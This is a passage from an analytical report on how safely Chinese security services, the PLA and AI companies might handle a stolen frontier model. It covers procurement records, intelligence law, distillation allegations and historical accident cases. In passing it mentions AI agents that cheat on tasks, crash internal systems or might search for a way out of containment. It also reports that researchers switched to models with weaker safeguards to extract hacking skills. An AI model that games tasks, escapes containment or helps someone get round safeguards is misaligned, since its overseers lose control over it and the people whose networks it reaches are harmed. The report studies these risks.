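The ministry's link to a think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, is also well established outside China. American intelligence analysts profiled it in 2011 as affiliated with the MSS, and many scholars describe it as one of the ministry's bureaus. Its staff write openly about AI. In a June 2026 article about Claude Mythos, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan, who directs the office of the institute's president, worried that power was becoming concentrated in a few technology companies and that this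 could intensify competition between states.

This analysis covers international politics rather than how to control a model, but it suggests that the ministry has specialists who follow frontier AI and could warn its leaders about incidents abroad. Those specialists might have no say in how a bureau sets up an agent.

### Police use of DeepSeek

The police's AI work is better documented. The police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, which is separate from the MSS, and some of their academies publish journals. Cheung and Lau found that police researchers described DeepSeek's models as tools for analysing faces, vehicles and crowds on surveillance video in real time. Other uses include combining the data in a case, writing incident reports and advising officers on the street. One article praised the technology for predicting trouble from traffic, online behaviour and demographic data.

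Most of these projects were still pilots in 2025, and local police forces continued to rely heavily on manpower. Cheung and Lau add that officers mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That is plausible, but they cite a book from 2024, before DeepSeek's models became widely known, so it is weak evidence of how officers used them.

Starting with pilots and paperwork limits the damage from a bad answer. A clerk can correct a draft report, but a false match on a surveillance camera can lead to an arrest. The police literature also acknowledges problems with data security, biased algorithms and transparency. Cheung and Lau do not mention any police tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though there would be little reason to run them on a model that drafts reports.

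The police have some relevant expertise, since a research institute of their ministry helped write the filing standard, but their practices may not resemble the MSS's. The police use AI on people inside China, in offices where many officials can see the results, whereas an MSS bureau attacking a foreign network works in secret. An AI agent that misbehaved during such an attack would do its first damage abroad.

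### How much to infer from the silence

A company's silence about safety counts against it to some extent, because good test results can help it win customers and impress investors. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has no such incentive. If it had an excellent procedure for containing AI agents, publishing it would reveal that the ministry ran agents and might help its targets detect them. The ministry would therefore look much the same from outside whether it was careful or careless, so the lack of published tests is no reason to think it careless.

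For the same reason, nobody can credit the ministry with precautions it might be taking in secret. Its experience of vetting staff and isolating networks would help it guard a model's weights, but isn't evidence that it would test how the model behaves.

A contractor's delivery terms for an AI agent would be better evidence of how careful the work is than the ministry's warnings or its silence. The terms might require the agent to attack only approved targets, keep a log its operators could not alter, and pass a test on a copy of a network before use. If they required only a certain number of successful break-ins, the case that the work is careless would be much stronger.

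## Whether the labs are separate from the military and the security services

A company's safety practices would not protect anyone for long if a stolen model soon passed from the company to the PLA or the MSS. American officials often assume that the model would be passed on, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to Hu Jintao, who introduced it in 2007. It is meant to bring civilian technology into the PLA and to let more civilian firms compete for defence contracts. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's goals.

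Accounts differ on how binding the policy is. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, writes that Beijing requires private companies and the armed forces to collaborate. McFaul and colleagues describe reforms that encourage such collaboration, with mixed success.

People use the word "fusion" for at least four relationships. The PLA may run a model whose weights a company has published, without asking the company. A contractor may build a military tool on such a model. The company may sell to the military or help it. Or the state may order the company to cooperate. How many of the company's safety practices could carry over to the model's new use depends on which of these is happening.

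### Military use of published models

Alibaba's Qwen models are open, so PLA engineers can download them as easily as anyone else. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that people outside Alibaba had made more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face alone by March 2026.

The PLA evidently does use such models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reported in April 2026 that the PLA had requested models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others in notices from the previous three years. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. CSET, where both researchers work, was still preparing a fuller study of these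 purchases, so their examples show the range of uses but not how common each one is. The PLA seems to favour DeepSeek. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek's models and only one that named Qwen.

None of this shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba helped. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely also built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI, and few people would conclude that those companies work for the PLA. The model named as DeepSeek-70B in the laboratory's request was probably one that DeepSeek had made by further training Meta's Llama. If so, Meta's work reached a Chinese military laboratory after DeepSeek downloaded Llama and the laboratory downloaded DeepSeek's version.

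A developer has no control over the copies of its models that the PLA downloads, so conscientious monitoring of its own customers has little effect on how careful the PLA is.

The best-documented way for the PLA to get the companies' models is to download published weights. A company is unlikely to publish weights it has stolen, so the PLA probably could not get a stolen model this way. Evidence that the PLA uses Qwen therefore does not show that it could get a secret model from Alibaba.

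### Tools built by contractors

Units that want a finished system often hire someone to build it. Cheung and Lau found that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and be capable of "intelligent attack". Another notice was for a DeepSeek model to be used with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

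The contractor who builds such a system decides which tools an agent can use, which actions need permission and whether anyone can read its logs, unless the PLA specifies these things. The contractor can do this work without DeepSeek knowing about the contract.

McFaul and colleagues provide the best public data on who the contractors are. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identified 1,560 winning organisations. They then looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and classed 243 of them (72 per cent) as "nontraditional vendors".

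The term covers any company that does not itself report being owned by the state, and McFaul and colleagues think many such companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. For example, a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which took investment from two provincial-level governments and sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone. The three-quarters figure therefore does not mean that this share of suppliers are ordinary civilian companies, let alone developers of frontier models. The suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe in detail do not include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

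The closest case is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, including one for a speech processing and translation system and one for a decision support system. The company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the national champion in speech technology, until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. A developer can evidently move its military business into a legally separate company while some of the same people continue to profit from it. Legal separation would therefore be weak evidence that a stolen model could not pass from one company to the other.

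If the PLA hired a contractor to build an agent around a stolen model, the safety team of a company like Zhipu would have no part in the work.

### Allegations that the companies help the military

The American government has made stronger claims about four of the companies:

| Company | American claim | Company's response | What public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | It advances China's military modernisation through AI research (Commerce Department, January 2025) | The decision has no factual basis | A state arms manufacturer proposed a military tool based on an open Zhipu model |
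| Alibaba | It gives the PLA data and technical help (White House memo, 2025); it contributes to military-civil fusion (Pentagon, June 2026) | Denies both claims and is suing the Pentagon | The PLA has asked for Qwen models |
| Baidu | It is a Chinese military company (Pentagon, June 2026) | The claim is "entirely baseless" | It has ties to the industry ministry |
| DeepSeek | It willingly supports military and intelligence operations (State Department official, June 2025) | Did not answer Reuters | The PLA often asks for DeepSeek models |

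The evidence in the last column falls short of showing that a company's own staff helped the PLA with a model.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. The one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, is that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It names no contract, military unit or product. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The listing could therefore reflect a secret contract, or only research that the PLA might find useful.

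Zhipu said that it "strongly opposes" the decision to include it in US export controls (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*). In its full statement, translated by Geopolitechs, the company stresses its origins in research at Tsinghua University. This is a weak defence, because McFaul and colleagues found that Tsinghua won seven of the PLA's AI-related contracts and has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile and space groups. But the contracts belong to the university, and Zhipu's origins there do not show that its engineers took part in this work.

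The most specific allegations concern Alibaba. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused the company of helping the PLA with operations against American targets. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and its employees passed on knowledge of unpublished software flaws. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false.

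At about the same time, Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress in a letter of 7 October that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). The Pentagon published a list with both names in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. O'Keeffe reports that it did so because White House officials objected to the removal of two memory-chip makers, so the withdrawal was not a sign of doubt about Alibaba. The Pentagon published the final list on 8 June.

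The Pentagon's stated reason for listing Alibaba was much less dramatic than the memo's claims. According to The Next Web (2026), the Pentagon called the company a contributor to military-civil fusion through its affiliation with the industry ministry, and mentioned an indirect link to the agency that manages state assets. The ministry has defence responsibilities and supervises seven universities that do a lot of research for the PLA, but it also guides the alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety pledge. An affiliation with it could therefore mean weapons research, safety work or ordinary supervision. The Pentagon may have classified evidence for the memo's claims, but its stated reason doesn't depend on them.

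Alibaba told Michigan Public (2026) that it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), Alibaba said in its lawsuit that none of its directors has a military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba, Baidu, and BYD Flagged as 'Chinese Military Company' by Pentagon* reported that Baidu said it would use every available option to get off the Pentagon's list.

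On 26 October 2026 a federal judge gave Alibaba a partial victory over a rule against Pentagon contractors that share lobbyists with the company. The judge did not rule on the US blacklisting itself, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*.

Even a ruling for the Pentagon might be weak evidence of what Alibaba does. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025. PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025) reports that the judge did not consider the Pentagon's evidence conclusive and disagreed with some of its findings about DJI's ownership. He still upheld the listing because he deferred to the Pentagon on national security and found enough evidence that DJI contributed to military-civil fusion. DJI complained that the same reasoning would apply to many companies the Pentagon has never listed. O'Keeffe similarly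 says that the policy itself could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company operating in the United States.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, in ways that went beyond making its models openly available, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. The second claim is consistent with what CSET and Reuters later found, but it is evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Only the first claim bears on whether DeepSeek is separate from the military and intelligence services, and no public evidence has confirmed it.

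Direct help from a company to the PLA, which most worries Washington, might preserve more of the company's safety practice than a download would. If the PLA rented a model on Alibaba's cloud, Alibaba could in principle log its use and fix faults, which it cannot do for a downloaded model. Direct help would also give a capable model to people who intend to use it for attacks.

### The duty to assist state intelligence

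People who claim that no Chinese company can refuse the state usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask for such help. These bodies include the MSS, military intelligence and the police's intelligence departments. The law does not give the same power to a military research institute or an ordinary PLA unit, though other laws might.

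Lawyers disagree about what a company must do when an intelligence officer asks for help. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, argued on behalf of the telecommunications company Huawei in 2018 that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers plant backdoors in their equipment. Those who read the law narrowly point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence bodies to respect the rights and interests of individuals and organisations. On this reading, a company could ask which legal power an officer was using and refuse a request that went beyond it.

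Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised Zhong Lun's argument in 2019, saying that the law's wording matters less than whether anything in the Chinese system could stop the government from demanding more than the law allows. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and people who obstruct intelligence work can by law be detained for up to 15 days. An executive who relied on Article 8 would take a considerable personal risk.

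Clarke's argument is more convincing for requests the leadership cares about, which would probably include one involving a frontier model, than for every request from every provincial bureau. A large company with connections in Beijing might delay a local officer, offer less than he asked for, or complain to his superiors. Because Article 7 also requires secrecy, outsiders probably wouldn't hear about the request or the refusal. The absence of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that companies always comply.

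Some American accounts treat the state's power to compel companies as if it were already in use. A report described by The Washington Times (2026) warns of the risk that the Party "directly wields AI systems", and lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers concerned. The law supports the claim that the Party could direct these companies, but not that it routinely does.

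An intelligence agency also has to know that a model exists before it can demand it. If a few engineers at a company had stolen a model and told nobody, the MSS might not find out for some time. The company might also tell the MSS voluntarily, hoping for protection if the theft became public. However the MSS learned of the model, an order to hand over the files would transfer it without the company's safety practice. To get the safety practice too, the MSS would have to ask for the engineers and listen to them.

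The law obliges Alibaba to help the MSS, but doesn't oblige the MSS to share a stolen model with Alibaba. The state might choose to share one, since military-civil fusion is meant to strengthen the economy as well as the army, but the procurement records show goods and services going to the PLA. The argument that it hardly matters who receives a stolen model depends on transfers in both directions, and the evidence for transfers from the state to the companies is much weaker.

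### Barriers and commercial interests

The PLA's buying habits are one reason to doubt that military-civil fusion is complete. In data from McFaul and colleagues, 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. State-owned enterprises' contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. State-owned companies are still largely shielded from competition for major weapons.

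The barriers are lower for AI than for missiles. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they were known to have bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. The notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so many failed bids by small companies may be missing. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the growth in private suppliers, because China's technology industry was expanding rapidly anyway.

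Only five of the 338 repeat winners have their headquarters in Zhejiang, although the province has become a centre for AI and is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek. This suggests that the best civilian developers are not necessarily the PLA's regular suppliers, at least in public contracts. The data excludes classified contracts, which the PLA might use for its most important work with these developers.

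The companies have financial reasons both to seek military work and to avoid it. Public contracts can lead to others that the PLA does not advertise, and they can bring higher margins than civilian sales. But an extra $170,000 means little to Alibaba, and a reputation for military work could cost it a great deal. In its lawsuit, Alibaba claims that the Pentagon listing has already caused irreparable harm and describes itself as the main gateway to the Chinese market for many American businesses, according to NDTV's *Alibaba Sues US For Being Linked To Chinese Military*. From 2027 the Pentagon will be barred from buying listed companies' products even through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

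Zhipu has less to gain from staying separate from the military because it sells mainly to domestic institutions. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) describes the company's closeness to the government as double-edged. US entity listings might weaken one of the incentives that keep companies and the PLA apart, because a company that has already lost access to American technology has less to lose from military work.

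Commercial interest also gives a company more reason to appear separate from the military than to be separate, because it could satisfy its foreign customers by hiding its military work. A company with a stolen model would already be hiding the theft, and helping the PLA with the model would add only one more secret.

### American developers' military work

American developers also work with their own military. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. O'Keeffe reports that John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, told reporters that Ford and General Motors would count as American military companies by the logic of the Pentagon's list.

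The contracts alone do not predict how careful a developer is. Anthropic and xAI received contracts with the same maximum value, yet Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index in 2026 and xAI received a failing grade. Supplying the PLA would not by itself show that a Chinese company had stopped testing its models or monitoring its agents.

Military work may put more pressure on limits on misuse. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

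That dispute shows how hard a military customer can push and how a company can resist in public. No Chinese developer is known to have had a similar dispute with the PLA or the MSS. This may be because Chinese developers agree to everything, because the PLA gets what it needs from published weights, or because such disputes stay secret. Alibaba has challenged the Pentagon in an American court, but it is hard to imagine a company publicly suing the MSS in China.

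### Signs of a working boundary

A company's statement that it is not a military company doesn't show whether it could keep a model from the PLA. The way it controls its most valuable models today would be better evidence. For example, the company might require two people from different departments to approve any copy of the weights, and it might record each copy in a log that neither of them could alter. An outside auditor could then check whether any copy had gone to a military customer, a state security bureau or a related company like iFlytek Digital.

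The auditor would also want to see how the company handled requests for exceptions. The most useful case would be one in which a military or intelligence body requested an unpublished model and the company refused or supplied something more limited. The auditor would need records of who made the decision, whether the company suffered for it, and whether the requester later got the model some other way. Refusing a small purchase by a local unit would not be enough to show that the company could resist the MSS.

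The secrecy duty in Article 7 would make such an audit difficult, because the company might have to hide the requests that mattered most. Former employees now living abroad might be able to describe them. Without their testimony, an auditor could establish that a company had a boundary against ordinary military customers, but not that it had one against the intelligence services.

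## How much care would remain around a stolen model used in secret

A company that managed to keep a stolen model from the PLA and the MSS might still handle it carelessly. The argument that a company would take more care than either of them depends on the company treating the stolen model like its own. But companies do part of their safety work because they are about to release a model, and a company would have good reason never to release a stolen one, or even to admit having it.

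### Practices that depend on a release

The company would drop filing first, because it does not apply to a model that only the company's staff use. The content tests would then lose their purpose. The company would still have its question bank and classifiers, but a team that wants help with code has little reason to check how a model discusses Taiwan. This would be a small loss, because the tests do not cover the most serious dangers.

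Model cards would disappear too, since nobody outside the company would need one. That would be a loss even though SemiAnalysis found test results for few Chinese releases. When a company plans to publish results, someone has the job of collecting them and deciding whether they are good enough to show outsiders, which nobody has to do in a secret project.

Losing outside testing would do more harm. Outsiders such as SaferAI and CAISI supplied much of what the public knows about how Chinese models behave, but they could not test a model they didn't know the company had.

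The thief might recover some of this from the developer's safety reports. American developers publish long ones on their major models, so a company that stole a released model could read what its developer had found, including how the model misbehaves as an agent. If the model was stolen before release, the thief might have no such report unless it had also copied the developer's internal one. The PLA and the MSS could read the same reports, so a company would gain no advantage over them.

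### Practices that could continue in secret

The company's engineers who have watched their own agents cheat on tasks or crash internal systems would still know what to look for in a stolen model. The company would also keep its red-teaming tools, sandboxes, network monitoring and controls on who can copy files. These work no matter who trained the model, as the case of Alibaba's agent ROME suggests.

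How much of this care the stolen model received would depend on how the company hid it. If the company gave the files to a small team and told nobody else, its red-teamers and security engineers would not know there was anything to test. The team might also ask for its computers to be exempt from monitoring in case the logs revealed the model.

Alternatively, the company could disguise the model as one of its own and let hundreds of engineers use it. The usual monitoring and red-teaming would then apply, though the testers would have false information about the model's training. The disguise might hold even if the model called itself Claude, because colleagues might assume that the company had trained it on Claude's answers, which American officials already accuse Chinese companies of doing.

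Secrecy also gives a company a new reason to be careful. If a stolen agent broke into another company's server, investigators might trace it and uncover the theft. The company might therefore confine a stolen model more tightly than its own agents, some of which have had open routes to the internet. But fear of discovery only encourages precautions against accidents that outsiders would notice. It wouldn't lead anyone to test whether the model could help make a pathogen, and it would give the company a reason to keep quiet after an accident.

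The practices most likely to continue are those that make the model more useful to the company, such as stopping a coding agent from cheating. The company would have less reason to remove a dangerous ability it doesn't use, because leaving it in the model harms nobody inside the company.

### The distillation allegations

There is no confirmed public case of a Chinese company running a frontier model from stolen weights. The closest parallel is the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

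On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and its answer. By September the company was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, though not Baidu. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these figures for four of them:

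| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | What Anthropic claims the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Did the same with some customers who used outside coding tools |
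| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Extracted Claude's reasoning and cleaned it for training GLM models |

The periods differ in length, so the daily averages are a fairer comparison than the totals. They are accurate only if the figures for May to July cover all 92 days.

Anthropic traced the campaigns it described in February through internet addresses and request metadata, and matched some of this data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has asked Congress to penalise them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI is a competitor too, but its similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September gives Anthropic's account some support, as Ruberry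 (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's commerce ministry rejected the charge when three American agencies made it in September, calling it groundless and a case of double standards, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had offered no evidence. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast ran as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

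In July, before Anthropic published its longer account, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers saw no evidence for the claims about that model.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A company could hardly ask the ministry for similar guidance about stolen weights.

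If Anthropic's account is right, secrecy made Moonshot and DeepSeek less careful with their customers' data. Both companies allegedly sent some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, which then reached an American company. DeepSeek passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. Neither company could have asked these customers for permission without revealing what it was doing. A team hiding a stolen model would have the same difficulty with anyone whose data the model handled.

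Zhipu's case suggests that a company can behave differently in public and in secret within one project. It published its own tests of GLM-5.3's hacking skill and held back the weights for two weeks. Anthropic claims that before the release, Zhipu researchers had covertly extracted hacking skills from another American developer's best model, using Claude mainly to grade the answers. It says they had first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because its safeguards got in the way. They then chose models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Zhipu did take real precautions with GLM-5.3, but that was a model the public was about to use.

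A distiller, however, gets only the answers to its own questions, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Someone who steals the weights gets all of them, possibly including some that nobody has discovered. A distiller also needs continued access to the original model, which a thief does not. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

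A developer can also monitor anyone distilling its model, as Anthropic did when it counted Alibaba's requests and saw what they were for. Anthropic thus unintentionally provided outside scrutiny, which someone who stole the weights would escape.

Stolen weights would start out safer than a distilled model in one respect, because they would keep the original's training to refuse harmful requests until the holder removed it. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. But a distilled model usually goes on sale under the company's own name, so the regulator and outside testers can see it. The allegations are therefore better evidence that companies would hide a stolen model than of how they would restrain it.

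### Whether secrecy makes accidents more likely

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can run dangerous technology without serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to argue that accidents are inevitable in the long run when a system has two features together. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

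AI agents with access to many tools fit this description well, because they can combine the tools in ways nobody foresaw and take many steps before a person reads about the first one.

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley were more optimistic. They developed high-reliability theory by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations trained constantly, had more than one person check critical steps and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. Their leaders treated safety as seriously as output. On a carrier, even a junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if something looked wrong.

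The two theories have different implications for secrecy. If Perrow is right, the danger comes mainly from the system's design, so an open company running the same agents would have accidents too. La Porte's theory implies that a secret organisation could be safe if it had these habits, although he also thought that well-informed outside observers helped keep organisations reliable.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the American military's control of nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in a system that had looked like a success for high-reliability theory, because it was secretive and disciplined and no weapon had gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at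 an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them. Sagan argued that organisations learn too little from such events, because people hide mistakes to avoid blame and secrecy keeps the lessons from other units.

### Sverdlovsk, naval reactors and SARS

On 2 April 1979, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 68 people died. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but a supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there, so his account is second-hand. If it is accurate, the first mistake was a failed handover between shifts, which could happen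 at any factory.

Secrecy did further harm after the accident, because the authorities blamed tainted meat and the doctors treating the victims did not learn where the disease had come from. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The Soviet Union had lied partly because it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and could not admit the accident without admitting to the programme. A company with a stolen model would be in a similar position, since it could not disclose an accident involving the model without admitting that it had it.

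The US Navy's reactor programme was also secret, but it has a very different record. By its own account, it has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. The Navy did lose two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, though it did not blame either loss on a reactor accident. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the programme for three decades, interviewed officers himself before letting them run a reactor. Examiners tested the crews, and his representatives in the shipyards reported to him rather than to the shipyard's managers. Congress and civilian nuclear officials also had some access. The programme kept its designs from the public but gave people outside each crew the power to find fault.

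The Soviet navy kept its submarine reactors secret as well and had several fatal reactor accidents. Secrecy cannot by itself explain either record.

The third case happened at a civilian institute, the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, where two researchers separately caught SARS in the laboratory in spring 2004. Investigators suspected that the source was virus the staff believed they had killed but had not properly tested. The infection spread to a nurse, relatives and others. Nine people fell ill in all, and the mother of one researcher died. The institute belonged to China's public health system and its staff published their research, but this did not prevent the infections.

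Openness made more difference to the response. The health ministry announced the cases within about a month of the first researcher falling ill, hundreds of people went into quarantine, and the World Health Organization joined the investigation. By July the government had punished several officials. China was under unusual pressure to be open because it had concealed the SARS epidemic in 2003, so a civilian institute cannot always expect such a quick response.

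These cases support Sagan's worry about learning better than they support the claim that secret work has more accidents. The naval programme was secret but apparently careful, and it had an inspector who knew about the work and could stop it. The Beijing institute made a serious mistake even though it was open. In Sverdlovsk, concealment kept useful knowledge from people who needed it. If a stolen agent damaged a hospital's network, the hospital might likewise not learn what had attacked it or how to look for other copies.

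Three well-known cases cannot give an accident rate, and secret programmes have surely had accidents that never became public. Engineers also understand reactors much better than anyone understands AI agents, and an agent, unlike a spore, might search for a way out of containment. Rickover had years to build his inspection system, whereas a stolen frontier model might be out of date within months. Its new owner would want to use it quickly, which is a reason to expect less care than the naval programme took.

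### The same stolen model in three places

Suppose someone copies an unreleased American model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The copy might go to a small team at a company, which uses it to write software and help train the company's next model. It might go to a laboratory at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which installs it on an isolated network to study it. Or it might go to a provincial bureau of the MSS, which hires a contractor to build an agent around it and break into a foreign telephone company.

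The following comparison is inference, because nobody has observed any of the three with a stolen frontier model. "Low" confidence means one new document could easily reverse the order.

| Part of safety practice | Likely order, most careful first | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Company, PLA laboratory, MSS bureau | The company's engineers have tested agents of their own; the bureau mainly needs to know that the model can break in | Low |
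| Limits on misuse | Company, then the other two about equal | The company wants software; the PLA and the MSS may want the model for deception and attacks | Moderate |
| Containment of agents | PLA laboratory, company, MSS bureau | The laboratory can work offline; the bureau's agent has to enter foreign networks | Moderate |
| Protection of the weights | PLA laboratory, then the other two about equal | The laboratory has guards and vetted staff; the company has neither to the same degree, and the bureau depends on a contractor | Moderate for first place, low for the rest |
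| Incident reporting | PLA laboratory, MSS bureau, company | Officers can tell superiors who already know about the model; the company would risk exposing the theft | Low |
| Outside scrutiny | About equal, and close to none | Few outsiders would know that the model was there | High |

The company would test only slightly better than the other two. All three would measure how well the model could hack, because they would want to know what they had. They would differ mostly in whether they checked for loss of control. The company's engineers have seen their own AI agents misbehave, and PLA researchers have at least written about AI that commanders cannot fully control. But a small, secret team at the company might not include those engineers, in which case the PLA laboratory might do better.

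A company would normally have the clearest duties to report an incident, but it comes last in that row because an honest report could lead the authorities to the stolen model. A PLA laboratory could report an accident to its superiors without that risk if they had approved the project. The laboratory's advantage may be limited, though, because officers also hide mistakes that could end their careers, as Sagan's work shows.

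Which unit holds the model matters as much as which organisation does. A PLA unit that connected the model to real targets would lose the laboratory's advantage in containment, and could be no more careful than the bureau. A central MSS laboratory that kept the model offline and asked the ministry's product testers to examine it might contain the model and protect its weights better than the company. If the MSS learned of the company's copy and ordered the company to hand over the files, the ministry would soon determine how carefully the model was handled.

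Several of the company's entries would change if it later released a product derived from the stolen model, for instance a smaller model trained on its answers:

| Part of safety practice | Change in the company's position |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Clearer lead, if the company tested the product as Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 |
| Limits on misuse | Clearer lead while the product ran on the company's servers, but much of it lost if the company published the weights |
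| Containment of agents | No change |
| Protection of the weights | Last, if it published the product's weights and so spread some of the stolen model's abilities |
| Incident reporting | First, for incidents that involved the product |
| Outside scrutiny | First, because customers and foreign testers could examine the product |

If the company offered the product to the public in mainland China, it would have to file it with the regulator, so the content tests would return too. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude suggests that a company would prepare for these tests even in covert work. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models. But to file the product, the company would have to hide where its abilities came from, so the regulator would be approving a model based on false information.

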